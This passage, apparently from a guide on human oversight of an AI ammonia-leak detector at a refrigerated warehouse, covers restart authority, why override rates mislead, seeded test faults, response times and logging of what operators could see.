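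Only the supply valve closes. The return pipe stays open so the remaining ammonia can flow back to the compressors, because liquid ammonia trapped between two closed valves expands as it warms and can burst the pipe. The supervisor authorises the restart because it sends staff back into the room and so affects more than the refrigeration system. The engineer must also agree, because she can interpret the leak test, and either of them can refuse.

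#### The gas alarm

A high ammonia reading measures the danger directly, and someone in the machinery room may have less than a minute to escape. No operator can investigate that quickly, so the trip stops the compressors immediately. The engineers who set the trip have therefore made the decision and are accountable for it. Stopping the compressors is reversible as long as the stock stays frozen, whereas a serious ammonia injury may be permanent. Before enabling the trip, the engineers would have to confirm that stopping is safe, including that relief valves can handle the rising pressure while the compressors are off.

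The site manager authorises the restart because it affects everyone in the building and may follow an emergency. The engineer's agreement shows that staff have found and repaired the leak, and the emergency services may know about injuries or gas elsewhere on the site. After six hours the stock will start to thaw, which will put the manager under pressure to restart before the leak test. Arranging refrigerated trailers in advance would let her wait.

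The defaults also avoid the weakness in Enbridge's ten-minute rule, which stopped applying once staff had an explanation. At the warehouse, the countdown stops only after two normal gas readings, even if staff have an explanation.

### Records that show whether oversight works

Companies often cite the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject. A low rate doesn't by itself prove that the AI is reliable or that staff trust it, though it may seem reassuring on both counts. Three invented sites, each with 100 recommendations, illustrate why.

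| Site | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides that were correct | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 2 | 38 |

Sites A, B and C all have an override rate of 2%. At site A, the operators caught every mistake. At site B, they rejected two correct recommendations and followed both wrong ones, so the site would have done better without the operators. At site C, they approved 38 needless or harmful actions. A high override rate is no easier to interpret, because operators may be correcting a poor detector or dismissing a good one.

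To tell these sites apart, a company has to record the outcome of each recommendation, whether or not operators followed it. Closing a valve prevents the harm that would have shown the alert to be true, so somebody has to test the pipe afterwards. Staff also need to check for leaks in a sample of dismissed alerts and periods without alerts. Otherwise the company will learn about missed leaks only when they become large.

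#### Response times

Response times can reveal decisions made too fast to include a check, but they can't confirm that a decision was good. An operator who approves an action two seconds after an alert has not read two gas sensors, but one who takes longer may not have read them either. In Senoner and colleagues' study, factory workers took about five seconds per picture with or without the heatmap, yet the group with it caught considerably more of the AI's mistakes. Response times also help test the limits in the authority table. If operators regularly take nine minutes over a suspected leak, a ten-minute limit leaves too little margin.

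#### Seeded test faults

A seeded fault is a simulated fault that a tester introduces without telling the operator. The warehouse can already judge its staff on 95 false leak alerts a year, but on only five real ones, so its tests should mostly simulate real leaks, including some that the detector does not report. The tester feeds recorded readings to the display while the real sensors and trips keep working, and intervenes before anyone evacuates.

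A few successful tests are weak evidence that operators detect leaks reliably. If operators find all of ten seeded leaks, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it is at least 90%, they would have to find 29 out of 29, which would take about 15 months at two tests a month. The calculation treats the tests as independent and equally difficult, so a company should vary the tests and report results by type of fault.

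Frequent tests could also lead staff to assume that a real leak is another exercise. They should respond to every alert as real until the tester tells them it is a test.

#### Logs of what the operator could see

An investigator needs to know which readings were on the operator's screen, which others the operator could have opened, how old the readings were and what the AI recommended at the time. The log should also record the model's version and threshold, since a later update may make it impossible to reproduce the alert.

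These details help distinguish two kinds of failure. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls it weak automation bias when people follow a system without consulting easily accessible contradictory evidence, and strong automation bias when they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. Suppose an operator keeps a valve open because the detector is silent, although both gas sensors are high. If the sensor page was closed, the warehouse could put the readings on the main screen. If she had opened the page and typed in the high values, moving the readings would not help, and her supervisor should ask why she believed the detector over the sensors.

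Even a detailed log can't show what an operator understood, because she may open a page without reading it. Such logging also amounts to close surveillance of staff. If managers use the log to rank operators, some will learn to open every page and wait a minute before approving. In the monthly reviews, supervisors should therefore ask the operator what each detector reading meant to her and what would have changed her mind.
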